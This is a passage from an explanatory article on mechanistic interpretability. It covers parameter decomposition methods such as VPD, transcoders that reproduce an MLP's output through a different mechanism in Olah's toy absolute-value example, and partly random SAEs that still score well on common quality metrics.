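The original method needed too much compute and was too unreliable for large models, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a replacement in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended it to GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball. In May 2026, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey decomposed a small language model with a newer method, VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD can decompose attention layers as well as MLPs, so it could help with routes that graphs with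 frozen attention miss.

With VPD, unexplained computation can sit in components that nobody has labelled or that the method wrongly treats as unimportant on a prompt. VPD guards against the second problem with adversarial ablation, which looks for ways to change the output by removing supposedly unimportant components. The researchers say in their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this step seemed important for finding the components that mattered, and that it casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits. The neuron circuits and the sparse-model circuits were both tested by setting the rest of the model to its average, which is an easier test to pass.

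A single component may also contain several mechanisms. One commenter on the announcement suggests that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The same problem could affect dense signals like those Sun and Stolfo found.

It is unclear how soon any of this will work on large models. The announcement, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but the paper says parameter decomposition will probably need further improvement as models get larger.

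Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe scaling the method as costly and risky because of the computing power it needs. They reduce the computation by decomposing only the parts of the model that process chosen inputs and using one large "catch-all component" for the rest. This brings back an unlabelled remainder. Unlike a stored error, it responds to changes in its input, but it would contain any hazardous mechanism that the model doesn't use on the auditor's chosen inputs.

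### Why low error is not enough

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different method from the one the MLP uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives. The network handles every number separately, with two neurons for each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned essentially the same solution as the original network. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this input and produced the whole answer, a mechanism the original network did not have. Using one feature instead of three reduced the penalty for feature activity.

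To see what could go wrong, suppose that this feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs and that no other feature is active nearby. The result is perfect on the repeated input but not on a slightly different one:

| First three inputs | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

On the repeated input, the error node would be zero, but the graph would still be wrong. It would show each of the three inputs affecting all three outputs, when each input affects only its own output. A transcoder can also omit real paths, as in the earlier example of two features that always occurred together.

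Olah points out that a transcoder has to match the real model after every layer, so it has little room to substitute a different method. As a remedy, he tried penalising the transcoder for responding differently from the MLP to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model, but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

The remedy should also reduce the effect of earlier features on the error, an effect that attribution graphs leave out. But Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition would add many small responses that a transcoder shouldn't copy. He also asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

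Common quality measures don't reliably detect a poor dictionary either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping part of each SAE random. The best-performing version kept every feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. One such SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Another scored 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90. These SAEs were also about as good as fully trained ones for making targeted edits to the model's factual answers.

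These SAEs were only partly random. Their directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, the limit set by a cosine similarity of 0.8, and their other parts could learn freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 58%. The results are still a warning against trusting a label just because it predicts when a feature is active.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. They did not test transcoders. They recommend checking that any proposed new kind of SAE clearly beats the partly random versions. An auditor could ask for the same comparison before relying on a dictionary's labels or on the absence of a path in graphs built with it.
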